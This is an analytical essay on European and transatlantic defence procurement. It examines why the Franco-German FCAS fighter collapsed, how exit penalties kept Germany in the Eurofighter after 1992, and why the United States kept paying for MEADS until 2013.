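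The two governments traded leadership across projects. France would lead on the fighter and Germany on a joint tank (Noll 2026, *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*). They divided responsibility for the fighter 50/50. Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French think tank IRIS, quoted by Tran, traces the failure to this decision, made on 13 July 2017. He thinks the governments never considered whether an equal split under French leadership would work, and that they should have given Dassault a larger share because it knew more about building fighters.

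Spain joined next. The French, German and Spanish chiefs of defence staff signed a common requirement, the High Level Common Operational Requirement Document, and the three defence ministers backed it with a letter of intent in Brussels on 14 February 2019.

Spain's entry made Dassault's position more awkward. Each country would now pay a third, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain. Under fair return, Airbus therefore got two thirds of the work and Dassault one third, even though Dassault was supposed to lead.

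Dassault called this unfair and asked for 51 per cent of the next phase, in which the companies would build and fly a prototype fighter and two types of drone. Tran (2026), in *Coalition of the Unwilling*, values the current study phase at €3.2 billion and says the next one would bring the total to almost €5 billion, so the new phase was worth about €1.8 billion. The difference between 51 per cent and a third of that is roughly €300 million, very little in a €100 billion project. Dassault presumably cared more about the control over the design that a majority would give it. By March 2026 it accepted dividing the work into thirds, as long as it could choose the subcontractors itself.

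### Know-how and know-why

Choosing subcontractors matters to the lead company because it is responsible for the result. If governments allocate the work by quota, the leader has to use whichever companies fill the quota, much as GEC Marconi had to assemble software from four countries. Dassault's chairman, Éric Trappier, wanted to repeat the arrangement used for the Neuron, an experimental combat drone, where Dassault led and five companies, including Airbus's defence division and Saab of Sweden, worked under it. His request was very close to what the British auditors had recommended thirty years earlier.

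Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted "interdependency", by which it meant sharing technology and management as well as work, in a way that reflected its German and Spanish units. Dassault wanted Airbus to be a subcontractor. Airbus had lost little by being a subcontractor on the Neuron, which was only a prototype, but the new fighter would probably be the only one either company designed for decades.

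The disagreement was largely about knowledge. Know-how lets a company make a part to a given design. Tran writes that Airbus also hoped to learn the "know-why", the reasoning behind the design, such as why engineers chose one shape of air intake over others. A company with only the know-how can build and maintain this aircraft but will struggle to design the next. Dassault had good reason to withhold the know-why, because Airbus also helps to build the Typhoon, which competes with the Rafale. Airbus had equally good reason to insist on it, because its two governments were paying for two thirds of the programme. Fair return could not settle the dispute, because a country's share of the money does not determine what its companies learn. According to Noll, the long dispute over intellectual property and leadership became a battle for technological dominance in the defence sector.

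Maulny thinks a joint company might have given Dassault and Airbus a common interest. But he thinks that Dassault would have rejected one, and that Airbus would have considered taking Dassault over.

On 6 February 2026 the German aerospace industry association and the metalworkers' union IG Metall jointly called for two fighters within FCAS. The union expected this to strengthen employment throughout the German supply chain, and the association said Germany had the money. Trappier blamed Airbus for the statement, although Airbus had not issued it. Macron insisted on one fighter. On 4 March Trappier told reporters that if Airbus would not work with Dassault, the project was dead.

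### The end of the joint fighter

Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. German officials told news agencies of the decision on 8 June, and the French president's office confirmed it, saying the German authorities had decided they could not put more pressure on the companies. Tran describes the outcome as a German withdrawal and Rinke as a joint decision. Germany seems to have ended its support first, and France, which by some accounts wanted more time to save face, then went along. Two days later Merz proposed that the countries concentrate on the combat cloud instead, and the FCAS name will continue without the fighter.

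The partners could leave at little expense because they had never signed the contract for the prototype. The existing contracts were due to end in 2026 anyway (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). The French defence minister told parliament that the project had taken eight years and €2.5 billion, and that almost all of this investment would help France continue working on a fighter (Space War, *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*).

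France has since decided to build the aircraft as a national programme. In October its air chief, General Jérôme Bellanger, told a parliamentary committee that other countries might still cooperate, but the aircraft would not depend on them. He wants it to fly conventional missions in 2040 and carry a new nuclear missile, the ASN4G, in 2050 (Ruitenberg, *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*, 2026). The draft defence budget for 2027 includes about €2.7 billion for the aircraft, subject to parliament's approval (Business AM, *La France souhaite développer elle-même un nouvel avion de combat d'ici 2029*, 2026).

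France may not be able to afford to develop a fighter alone. Trappier says a new one would cost less than €50 billion, though he has an incentive to keep the figure low. If France would spend €50 billion alone, the square-root rule implies that three partners would have spent about €87 billion together, or €29 billion each, so going alone would cost France about €21 billion more. Renaud Bellais of the Fondation Jean Jaurès, another French think tank, called the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for Dassault and France because the country lacks the money to develop the aircraft by itself. France's budget deficit is forecast to be 5.2 per cent of GDP in 2026, against a European target of 3 per cent.

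Germany has not chosen a successor project. Airbus and seven other companies, most of them German, offered in June to build a fighter, but Defence Minister Boris Pistorius has ruled out a purely national project because he thinks German industry could not manage it alone. In November he named two options and promised a decision by the end of March 2027 (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Pistorius*). Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the rival fighter project of Britain, Italy and Japan, or Airbus could develop a new aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s.

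In an internal paper that leaked in October, German officials preferred a new aircraft with Sweden and Spain (Linnemann 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*). Linnemann notes that somebody may have leaked it to improve Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries. Those countries differ in how much they want Germany to join. Britain has invited it to take part, but the Financial Times reported in November that the Italian defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and would offer observer status instead. Italy denied this and described observer status as a first step towards full membership. Linnemann doubts the denial (2026, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*).

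Spain has not yet agreed on an aircraft to design and is mostly waiting for Germany. *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri* (Fernández, 2026) reports that its defence ministry has had contacts with Sweden and is continuing work on a combat cloud. *Defensa lanza un plan de transición de 1.000 millones para la industria* (Pita, 2026) reports that Spain has also set aside more than €1 billion so that companies such as Indra and Airbus can keep their design skills while it negotiates with Germany.

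### Did the two countries need different aircraft?

Many people involved blame the companies. Pistorius said that both governments would very much have liked to continue but that their hands were tied. Maulny calls the disagreement industrial. The best evidence for this view is that the three chiefs of defence staff had signed a common requirement. From the outset, France had also wanted a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, so Germany knew about both needs when it joined and still worked with France for years. The partners could not sign the contract in 2026 because they disagreed about leadership and suppliers.

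Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The common requirement was a high-level one, as its title says, and officers can agree on a general vision without agreeing on an aircraft. In 1984 five air chiefs signed a much more detailed staff target, and their governments still could not agree on the aircraft's weight. Bellanger told parliament that he and his German counterpart shared a vision of future air combat, but the common requirements he said they both wanted were for the combat cloud. Ministers also have an obvious motive to blame companies.

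Merz gave the opposite explanation, saying that Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. He also questioned whether it needed a new crewed fighter at all. Rinke likewise reports that the two sides had widely differing requirements, in addition to their disputes over control and technology. Being able to carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier would affect the whole design. An aircraft that lands on a carrier needs a stronger structure and undercarriage and has to fit on the ship, and one that carries a large missile needs room for it and enough power to lift it. Germany would have helped pay for compromises that did not benefit its air force.

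The tank project supports Merz's explanation. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told German radio that differing military requirements had caused trouble there too. The German army wants maximum protection and firepower for NATO's eastern flank, while France has favoured lighter tanks that it can send abroad by air. The two countries would expect to fight in different places whoever led the projects. Germany's needs may also have changed after 2017. In 2022 it ordered 35 American F-35s to replace its Tornados, including as carriers of American nuclear bombs, which gave it less reason to want a nuclear-capable European fighter.

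Merz's explanation fits the timing poorly, however. French requirements that Germany had accepted for years became a reason to separate only when the companies were deadlocked. And in the passages Tran quotes, the German industry association and union defended their two-fighter proposal by citing planning certainty and jobs.

### Four questions for a disputed requirement

Participants rarely admit that a military requirement protects a factory, and some may not realise it, so their behaviour is better evidence of their motives than their explanations are. The questions below apply to one party and one demand at a time, because a government can be sincere about one feature and not about another.

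| Question | If the military need is real | If the demand protects an industrial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Does the position move when the technical evidence moves? | The party changes its figure once studies show the effect | The party keeps the figure and finds a new reason for it |
| Would a variant satisfy the party? | It accepts a common design with a national version | It still wants a separate aircraft |
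| Would the party accept its requirement under another's leadership? | Yes, if the specification is secure | No, even if the others concede the specification |
| Does it later build or buy what it said it needed? | Yes | It drops the feature |

Germany clearly decided on technical evidence in 1985, when Wörner accepted a heavier aircraft on his own experts' advice. There is much less evidence about FCAS. The 1985 dispute left a long record of figures for weight, thrust and wing area, while the figures in public accounts of FCAS are mostly shares of the work. This is only weak evidence that the FCAS dispute is industrial, because the government files are still closed.

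A variant could probably have met most of the French need. The Rafale already exists in air force and naval versions, and Germany could have bought a land-based version of the new fighter without the nuclear equipment. Germany would still have paid for an airframe large enough to carry the French missile, so part of its objection would have remained. But the partners could have solved that by charging France for the extra cost, and the problem did not by itself require two aircraft.

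Both countries' behaviour over leadership suggests an industrial interest. In August 2026 Trappier said that Dassault does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries but would offer them cooperation, according to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026). He would very probably have refused even a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from a carrier if Airbus had led the design, though nobody offered him one. Germany accepted French leadership in 2017, and Airbus continued to accept it in name, but not on terms that would have made Airbus a subcontractor.

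Germany's conduct since June shows more clearly that it wants a role in developing the aircraft. GCAP is due to enter service in 2035, several years before any new German project could. If Germany only needed a fighter, it could become an observer and presumably buy the finished aircraft. Linnemann writes that Berlin could hardly accept this, because an observer has no part in design or development, and the government's aviation strategy says that Germany should lead the next fighter programme or substantially shape it.

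What each country builds is the most convincing evidence of whether its stated requirements were sincere, but it arrives too late to help negotiators. So far, France is planning the aircraft it said it needed. The ASN4G missile sets the timetable, and the planned carrier, *France Libre*, will need fighters. But these are still plans, and the money may run out. Merz had expressed doubts about crewed fighters, yet five months after the collapse his defence minister was deciding which partners to build one with. Germany has shown no sign of wanting a carrier aircraft or a nuclear role for the new fighter, so that part of its position appears to have been sincere.

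France therefore probably did have special needs that did not interest Germany. But both countries had accepted this difference since 2017, and a variant could have reduced it. The struggle over who would lead and who would learn to design a fighter better explains why the project ended. The difference in needs probably made it easier for Merz to give up the project.

The German decision may provide a further check. In the leaked paper, officials wrote that Germany, Sweden and Spain have very similar military requirements. Saab's chief executive has said he would be interested in working with Airbus if Saab kept its independence and Airbus respected Saab's intellectual property. If the three countries start a fighter together and the companies still fall out over leadership, it will be difficult to blame differences in military requirements.

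## The cost of leaving: Germany and the Eurofighter after reunification

France left the European fighter in 1985 and the Franco-German fighter ended in 2026. Leaving cost little in both cases because nobody had yet signed for the next phase. Germany tried to leave the Eurofighter at a worse time, in 1992, four years after signing the MoU for development. Its defence minister, Volker Rühe, declared the aircraft dead that August but agreed in December to carry on with it.

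### A fighter for a threat that had gone

German ministers worried about the cost of the aircraft well before they had any reason to doubt the need for it. Ritchie writes that in November 1987 Wörner told the other three defence ministers that costs had doubled in two years and that he could not count on his own government's support. In 1989 the German armaments director wanted the programme to proceed on a "design to budget" rather than a "design to requirement" basis. Germany also resisted the other three partners' preferred radar until May 1990, when the partners signed a side letter protecting Germany against the cost of late delivery.

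The aircraft was meant to defeat the Soviet bloc's new fighters, but by then the bloc was breaking up. The FDP, the smaller party in Germany's coalition, had withdrawn its support for the project in January 1990. The British government does not seem to have been alarmed. That March, the procurement minister, Alan Clark, told an MP that he had commissioned no study of what would happen if Germany withdrew (Hansard, 1990).

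Reunification then left Germany with the cost of rebuilding the east, and by the summer of 1992 polls showed that 84 per cent of Germans opposed the fighter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Euro-Fighter Project Grounded by Peace*. Rühe's ministry argued that the threat had changed completely, and a spokesman said even a cheaper version would be oversized. Officially, at least, the ministry objected to the requirement as well as the price.

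This argument had some merit. Voß and Brzoska reproduce a forecast that Russia's fleet of combat aircraft would shrink from 3,514 in 1995 to 1,310 in 2010, fewer than Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Sweden would have between them. But Malcolm Rifkind, the British defence secretary, thought it unwise to make assumptions about the next 30 years when nobody could predict what would happen in Moscow the following week. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine just under 30 years later. Rifkind also pointed out that Iraq and Iran already had modern Russian fighters.

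### June to December 1992

Spain had already cut its planned order from 100 aircraft to 87 in February, and Germany had signalled that it would prefer 140 to the 250 it had planned. On 30 June the German coalition parties approved Rühe's decision not to buy the fighter. He proposed a lighter, cheaper aircraft with fewer weapons, and wanted to invite other countries to join.

Rühe took this proposal to London on 6 July. Rifkind set out most of the British case in the House of Commons the next day (Hansard, 1992). He said that a smaller aircraft would need a new airframe, engines and equipment. It would cost at least 20 per cent more than the existing design and could arrive up to eight years later. Rifkind did not dispute Germany's legal right to stay out of production, but he said that it was still committed to paying another £1 billion towards development.

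The four ministers met in Madrid on 4 August and agreed to stay together at least until the end of October. They commissioned an industry study of cheaper alternatives and asked their military chiefs to review the requirement. Rühe told reporters that the Jäger 90, the German name for the aircraft, was dead, and that he wanted a new aircraft for less than DM 90 million (Bellamy 1992, *Deal agreed on Euro-fighter*). The Spanish minister said his country could not afford to produce the aircraft as it stood. Britain was looking into building it alone.

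Rühe restated his position to the Bundestag's defence committee on 21 September. In October the companies delivered their study, which kept the existing design and found savings in equipment, logistics and investment. A few days later Britain announced that it would continue with the original programme, alone if necessary, and suggested that Italy and Spain continue with it.

Rühe's position weakened quickly after that. He removed two senior civil servants in October and forced the two top procurement officials into early retirement soon afterwards. *Heads roll as Germany tries to save face over European fighter* (Eisenhammer, 1992) reported that the ministry blamed the first pair for not making clear to Rühe how hard it would be to get out of the development contracts. On 11 November the Social Democratic opposition asked, in a set of questions titled *Beendigung des Rüstungsvorhabens Jäger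 90* (Kolbow, Leidinger and colleagues, 1992), whether the announced exit had been a sham. On 25 November Rühe told parliament that the existing development would be steered towards new requirements.

The four ministers agreed in Brussels on 10 December 1992 to proceed with a modified aircraft. Voß and Brzoska date this agreement to December 1993, which must be a mistake. *Germans back new fighter aircraft* (Bellamy, 1992) reported on 11 December 1992 that the ministers had agreed the night before, and the German government had told parliament a few days earlier that they would decide that month. Voß and Brzoska also date the MoU that put the changes into effect to April 1995, but Barrie and Jeziorski reported in Flight International that it was still unsigned that May.

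### The exit terms

The best official German description of the exit terms is *Beendigung des Rüstungsvorhabens Jäger 90* (1992), the government's reply to the opposition's questions, which the Bundestag published on 1 December that year. Germany was committed only to development. It could leave after consultation and notice periods totalling nine months for the airframe contract and ten for the engine contract. A nation that left or demanded a change had to pay the resulting costs, up to the total of its remaining obligations, though the details were negotiable.

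The rules on leaving and on changes were equally awkward for Rühe. Germany would have to pay for the disruption if he pulled out, and would also have to pay if he insisted on a lighter aircraft without his partners' consent.

In April 1988, shortly before Britain, Germany and Italy signed the development MoU, the British defence secretary, George Younger, gave ministers a longer account of the proposed terms in a memorandum that Ritchie reprints. A departing partner would pay to run down its own industry's work, to transfer the means of production if the others wanted them, and to meet other costs of enabling the programme to continue. The total could not exceed its share of the development budget. Younger's officials estimated the cost to Britain of leaving in late 1992, by which time they expected it to have spent £520 million.

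| Situation in late 1992 | Further cost to Britain (1986/87 prices) |
|---|---|
| All four partners agree to stop | £180 million |
| Britain leaves and the programme then ends | £230 million |
| Britain leaves and the others continue | £380 million |
| Britain stays and completes development | about £1,280 million |

Younger told his colleagues that these terms were severe enough to minimise any risk of the partners letting Britain down. They look less severe in his own figures, which show that Britain would have paid under a third of its remaining development costs if it alone had left. But the officials called this a rough estimate, because a precise one would have required a quotation from industry based on "highly controversial assumptions". The only firm figure was the upper limit. If the German terms were similar, Rühe faced a bill of between about a third and all of Germany's remaining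 development costs, and he would have had to negotiate it with partners who wanted him to stay.

A leaver's bill also depended heavily on the other partners, and by these estimates it was lowest if all four stopped together. Bellamy reported that Rühe wrongly expected Italy and Spain to follow Germany, and that he had apparently overlooked MoU provisions that imposed penalties as long as even one partner continued. Italy wanted a cheaper aircraft but still wanted the project to go on, and Spain stayed despite its doubts about production. Britain then said it would continue alone, which made a joint termination impossible.

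The exit terms made Britain's announcement more credible. A departing partner had to contribute to the cost of continuing without it, so Germany would have helped pay for the programme it wanted to stop.

### When leaving pays

A government in Germany's position should leave if and only if *O* − *X* > *S*, where *O* is the value of its outside option, *X* the exit cost and *S* the value of staying. It should count only future costs and benefits, because it cannot recover what it has already spent.

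The figures below are an illustration based on 1992 estimates. The partners had spent about £5 billion of an expected £8 billion on development, so Germany's 33 per cent share of the remaining £3 billion was about £1 billion, the figure Rifkind gave. The example assumes that the exit cost would reach its upper limit, so Germany would owe this £1 billion whether it stayed or left. It also assumes that Germany wanted 140 aircraft and that each type would serve it equally well, so the options differ only in cost. The price of DM 90 million agreed by December was 30 per cent below the previous one, which must have been about DM 129 million. The table converts marks at December's rate of about 2.47 to the pound.

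| Germany's choice | Development or exit cost (£ billion) | 140 aircraft (£ billion) | Total still to pay (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, at the old price | 1.0 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Stay, at the reduced price | 1.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Leave, and get a lighter aircraft at Rühe's target of DM 90 million | 1.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Leave, and pay 20 per cent above the old price, as Britain warned | 1.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

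In the summer of 1992, whether leaving would save money depended on whose forecast was right. It would save £2.2 billion if Rühe could get a new fighter for DM 90 million, but cost about £1.5 billion extra if the British were right. Both sides had an interest in their own forecast, but Rühe's was harder to believe because his price had to cover a second development programme.

By December the partners were offering him his own target price. Even on his forecast, leaving could then save nothing, and the new aircraft might come years later. If leaving cost only 30 per cent of the remaining development bill, as the British estimates of 1988 suggest, it would still have saved £0.7 billion on that forecast, which is little given the risk of starting again.

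The table does not include the £5 billion already spent. Rifkind argued that taxpayers would lose the benefit of that money if the partners started again. That loss alone is not a good reason to continue, but the money had paid for a nearly complete design, two finished test aircraft and 15 engines for ground tests. This work made the Eurofighter cheaper to finish than a new aircraft would be to develop, and the calculation should include that difference.

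The weakest part of the example is the assumption that all the aircraft were equally useful. A written answer in Hansard (1992) shows that British ministers, judging against the RAF's requirement, considered the American F-16 and the Swedish Gripen cheaper than the Eurofighter but much inferior. A country that needed less might have found either aircraft adequate and avoided paying to develop a new one. But according to Rifkind, the Germans wanted to design a completely new aircraft.

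### What the threat won

The Brussels agreement renamed the aircraft Eurofighter 2000 and left its airframe and engines unchanged. The ministers expected cheaper production methods to save all four countries between 12 and 20 per cent. A country that accepted simpler equipment could save up to 30 per cent. The RAF would probably take the most sophisticated version and Germany the least. The ministers also postponed production, but planned to start it in time for the air forces that needed the aircraft in 2000.

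Rühe could fairly claim some of the credit for the lower price. In the summer the British had thought that changes to production might save about 10 per cent. He could claim less credit for the choice of equipment, because Rifkind had already suggested in July that each country could pick the components it needed. The Social Democrats' defence spokesman called the expected compromise a "giant label swindle". Rühe also failed to get a smaller aircraft. In December he accepted a cheaper Eurofighter, although his ministry had said in June that such an aircraft would still be oversized.

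The expected price rose above what had been promised. In May 1995 Germany's federal auditors estimated that each aircraft would cost up to DM 170 million, a figure the defence ministry ridiculed. Voß and Brzoska report the auditors' estimate as closer to DM 150 million. Jörg Huffschmid, who wrote the German part of their study, estimated DM 175 to 195 million, including weapons and assuming an order of only 100.

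British estimates rose less. According to Hansard (1998), the government expected to pay about £11.5 billion for production, the investment needed for it and initial support. That is about £50 million for each of the 232 aircraft, compared with the DM 90 million (£36.5 million) Rühe promised in 1992. Inflation accounts for less than half of the difference. The two figures may not cover the same things, and Britain was buying a better-equipped aircraft, but all of these estimates put the price well above what Rühe had promised.

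### 140 aircraft or 180

Germany had cut its planned order from 250 aircraft to 140 but did not want its factories to lose work in proportion. The original agreement based each country's share of production on how many aircraft it bought. Parry and Jeziorski reported in November 1995 that an order for 140 entitled Germany to 23 per cent of the work. It was asking for 30 per cent, on the grounds that it had paid for about a third of development.

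The other partners had little reason to agree, since their own companies would have had to give up the difference. The obvious solution was for Germany to buy more aircraft. Jeziorski reported that programme officials expected it to order about 180, which would keep its share at 30 per cent, but that Rühe had not yet formally backed a larger order. He had become known for cutting the programme, and a parliament worried about the budget would see buying more aircraft as a retreat.

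Germany raised its order from 140 aircraft to 180, or 29 per cent of the 620 that the four countries agreed to buy. Since the threat had not grown since 1992 and the price had gone up, the increase is strong evidence that the German requirement by this stage partly served German factories. The 40 extra aircraft would cost DM 3.6 billion at the promised price and DM 6.8 billion at the auditors' highest estimate.

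Spain was also considering withdrawal, as its defence ministry confirmed in November 1995, and the newspaper El Mundo suggested that it was waiting for Germany to leave first. Spain had reason to wait, because under the exit terms the first country to leave risked paying a higher penalty for leaving alone. Parry and Jeziorski put Spain's penalty at 150 billion pesetas, or $120 million. But 150 billion pesetas were worth about $1.2 billion, so one of these figures is wrong by a factor of ten. The larger sum would be around three quarters of Spain's share of an £8 billion development, which seems high for a programme so far advanced. Germany did not leave first, and Spain stayed in the programme.

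The partners signed the production agreements on 22 December 1997, five years after the Brussels meeting. The Independent put the cost of the whole programme at £40 billion, of which British taxpayers would pay £16 billion.

### Protection or a trap?

The exit terms probably protected the programme in 1992. Without them, Germany could have stopped paying with a third of its development bill outstanding, and Spain, which was already short of money, might well have followed. British Aerospace claimed it could supply the RAF with 250 aircraft at the same price if only three countries took part. If that was true, Germany's departure alone would have done Britain little harm. But the company badly wanted the order, and its claim did not cover the loss of a second partner.

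The terms explain only indirectly why Germany stayed after 1997. Germany was not obliged to produce the aircraft, as its government had told parliament, and it could have declined to sign. But by then it had paid for its share of a finished design, so any other new fighter would have meant paying for development twice. The penalties kept Germany in the programme long enough for the Eurofighter to become its cheapest way to get a new fighter of that class.

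Germany was divided over the aircraft. Rühe, the FDP and most voters opposed it, but the German aircraft industry and influential members of the governing parties wanted it. The Bavarian Christian Social Union's leader in the Bundestag publicly accused Rühe of ignoring a party decision. British MPs said that the German air force also supported the aircraft. The exit terms strengthened the project's German supporters against their own minister.

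Keeping Germany in delayed the other partners by several years. The partners took more than two years to turn the Brussels agreement into an MoU and a revised development contract, and the dispute over production shares held up the next phase. Some of this delay suited Italy and Spain, which were also short of money. Britain wanted the aircraft soonest and probably lost the most from waiting. On balance the penalties seem to have been worth having, because the programme survived and all four countries eventually bought the aircraft. But the penalties could not make a reluctant government cooperate quickly or buy as many aircraft as it had promised.

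Britain itself later risked penalties under the same kind of agreement. In 2009 the Treasury wanted to abandon the last batch of Typhoons, and Barker (2009) reported in the Financial Times that cancelling it could cost more than £2 billion in penalties. Britain ordered 40 more aircraft that July. It then relied on a clause in the 1997 production MoU that capped each country's liability at a fixed cost, and declared that it had met its commitment, according to Flight International. It had taken 184 of its 232 aircraft and was diverting 24 of those to Saudi Arabia. The other partners cut their final orders in proportion. The National Audit Office (2011) found that by 2011 the four partners had contracted for a total of 472 aircraft.

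## Paying to finish a weapon one will not buy: the United States and MEADS

The Eurofighter's exit terms kept Germany in the programme until it had good reason to buy the aircraft. The United States faced similar terms in 2011, when it decided not to buy the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) after working on it with Germany and Italy for about 15 years. It kept paying for development until 2013 because leaving at once would have cost about as much.

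### What the three countries wanted

MEADS was meant to replace Patriot, the American system of radars, launchers and missiles that shoots down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, Patriot took too long to pack up and could not cross rough country with advancing troops. It also could not defend in all directions, so a cruise missile flying low over the terrain might get past it by attacking from the side or rear. Flying a Patriot battalion to a war would take 77 trips by the largest American transport aircraft, compared with 36 for a MEADS battalion.

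The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2013) sets out the technical aims. The radars would cover the full 360 degrees. The equipment would fit into the smaller C-130 transport and protect troops advancing up to 400 kilometres a day. While the system was running, crews would be able to connect any launcher, radar or command post that met a common network standard, including those from outside the programme. The partners called this "plug and fight".

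France took part in the early talks but dropped out for lack of money before the first MoU in May 1996. The United States paid 60 per cent of the phase it covered, Germany 25 and Italy 15, and each was free to leave before the next phase. For the development phase, Defence IQ's *MEADS Gets Go-Ahead to Move to Next Stage* gives their shares as 58, 25 and 17 per cent. The partners signed the development MoU in 2004 and 2005 and capped development costs at $4 billion in 2004 prices.

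The MEADS partners' requirements differed less visibly than those for the European fighter. In 2004 the partners extended an earlier contract by seven months, partly to settle updated requirements, according to FlightGlobal. The Americans planned to run their batteries from a national command post instead of the joint one, and Germany paid for a second missile, the IRIS-T SL, to use alongside the American PAC-3 MSE. But the partners differed most in how much they depended on MEADS. For the US Army it was one of several defences against missiles, while the German and Italian defence ministries (2013) told Washington that it would be the basis of their future air and missile defence.

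GAO found that approval to release technical information to the partners had taken as long as 259 days. The United States restricted some of this information to Americans, so German and Italian officials could not judge whether the American technology was the best or cheapest available.

### The decision of February 2011

In August 2010 MEADS passed its critical design review, which checks whether a design is ready to build and test. The MoU then required the partners to review whether to continue. They had first planned to start production in 2007, then in 2014, but the NATO agency managing the programme now proposed 2018 at the earliest. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) Fact Sheet* (2011) describes three options. The table combines the fact sheet's figures with the exit cost estimates that officials gave Congress the following month.

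| Option | Further cost to the United States | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | roughly $800–850 million | Nothing more |
| Pay up to the MoU ceiling | $804 million | Prototypes, flight tests and design data |
| Complete development | at least $1,780 million, plus $800 million to certify the system and connect it to other US defences | A finished design, but no weapons to field |

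The Pentagon chose to pay up to the ceiling, for a total contribution of $2.3 billion, and then stop. The remaining money would fund a "proof of concept" that Germany and Italy could develop further if they wished.

The Pentagon's main argument was that it could not afford both MEADS and Patriot. MEADS would reach American units only around 2020 and would take many years to replace Patriot, so the army would still have to modernise the old system. The Pentagon also argued that a mix of existing systems could provide some of the same protection, including all-round coverage, though it admitted that this meant accepting some risk. It did not argue that the need for MEADS had gone, unlike Germany, which had argued in 1992 that the need for the Eurofighter had gone.

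### What leaving would have cost

Officials gave different accounts of the MoU's withdrawal terms. Rutherford reported in Defense Daily that the Army secretary, John McHugh, had told senators that a country leaving before the demonstration had to pay everything it would have paid up to that point. Ahern's *Ballistic Missile Defense Program Progress* (2011), the testimony of a Pentagon procurement official, described the obligation more narrowly: the United States expected to be liable for the cost of ending the contracts unless all three partners agreed to stop. The German and Italian ministers later wrote that a departing country had to give formal notice, keep paying until its withdrawal took effect and cover all the contract costs its departure caused.

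If McHugh was right, leaving could never be cheaper than staying. Under the other two accounts, the cost of leaving depended on the state of the contracts, and later figures fit those accounts better. In April 2012, the Pentagon estimated that withdrawal would cost $348 million, according to SpaceNews. It was then asking Congress for $400.9 million for the final year, so leaving would have been about 13 per cent cheaper.

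The claim that leaving cost as much as staying was therefore roughly right, at least by 2012, but there was little evidence for it in 2011. McHugh admitted that he did not know the exact sum, and he could not tell senators who the U.S. negotiators of the agreement had been.

### Two laws for one year

Members of both parties objected to spending $800 million on a weapon that American soldiers would never use. McHugh called MEADS an under-performing programme and, according to Inside Defense, told a House committee that the Army was not convinced the proof of concept was viable.

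Defense Daily reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to cut the whole 2012 funding request for MEADS. Congress provided $390 million, but withheld three quarters of it until the Pentagon submitted a plan to either end the programme or complete it with that year's money. Germany and Italy did not agree to a restructuring and insisted on the US payment for 2013.

Congress then passed two defence laws for 2013 that contradicted each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense* explains that the annual policy law barred the Pentagon from spending anything on MEADS. The annual spending law nevertheless provided $380.9 million for either the last year of work or the cost of ending the programme sooner.

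Between the two votes, on 29 January 2013, the German and Italian ministers wrote to the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta. They warned that they would treat a missed payment as a unilateral withdrawal, and put the damage to their countries at more than $400 million. Kington and Muller noted that this was almost exactly the sum Congress hoped to save (*Abandoning the MEADS missile defense program may cost the U.S. more*, 2013).

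House members had already asked the Pentagon to remind both countries that only Congress could commit American taxpayers' money. They were right about American law, but this meant the partners' protection under the MoU depended on a new vote every year. Germany had involved its parliament earlier. According to the U.S. Army, the other two partners amended the MoU in March 2005 to give the Bundestag more time to decide, and Germany signed that April.

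Senator Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire made a last attempt to remove the money in March 2013. In a speech recorded in the Congressional Record's *Recognition of the Minority Leader* (2013), she called MEADS a "missile to nowhere" and complained that Senate leaders would not allow a vote on her amendment. The Lexington Institute, in *Senate Rebuffs Ayotte Bid To Strip Funding For Air Defense System*, accused her of protecting constituents who worked at a nearby Patriot factory. The institute has received money from Lockheed Martin, the main American contractor for MEADS. Local jobs may have influenced Ayotte, but they do not explain why Carl Levin of Michigan, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, also called the spending a waste.

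The final American contribution was smaller than Congress had approved, probably because of that year's automatic budget cuts. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) shows $348.2 million for 2013 and nothing afterwards. Coincidentally, this was almost exactly what the Pentagon had expected withdrawal to cost.

The Pentagon had argued for staying in MEADS partly so that all three countries could "harvest" the technology. In December 2013 Congress prohibited any further spending on the programme. It also dropped a House proposal to have the Army look for uses for the technology in other systems, according to *U.S. Blocks Funding for Lockheed MEADS Program* (2013).

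### Three flight tests

The system passed all three of its flight tests, held at White Sands in New Mexico. In the first, in November 2011, the launcher fired a missile at a simulated target attacking from behind, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *MEADS completes first flight test, demonstrates ability to defeat target* (2011). On 29 November 2012 the radar, launcher and command post worked together to find and destroy a target drone. A year later the system intercepted two targets approaching from opposite directions, one of them a ballistic missile. Defaiya's *MBDA, Lockheed Celebrate 10 Years of MEADS Cooperation* (2014) calls this the first such double intercept.

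These tests are good evidence that MEADS could defend in all directions, which Patriot could not, but they do not show that it met the whole requirement. After the second test, the Department of Defense still listed the demonstrated performance as "to be determined" for every unclassified requirement, including mobility and plug and fight. The partners had also given up on completing development under the MoU, so whoever wanted the weapon would have to pay for the remaining work.

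### Germany and Italy after 2013

In May 2014 the manufacturers hoped for a follow-on contract from Germany and for Polish participation, according to Shephard Media's *ILA 2014* (2014). The next month Poland eliminated MEADS from its competition because it wanted a system that NATO countries already used, a condition MEADS could hardly meet once its largest customer had left. Poland later bought Patriot.

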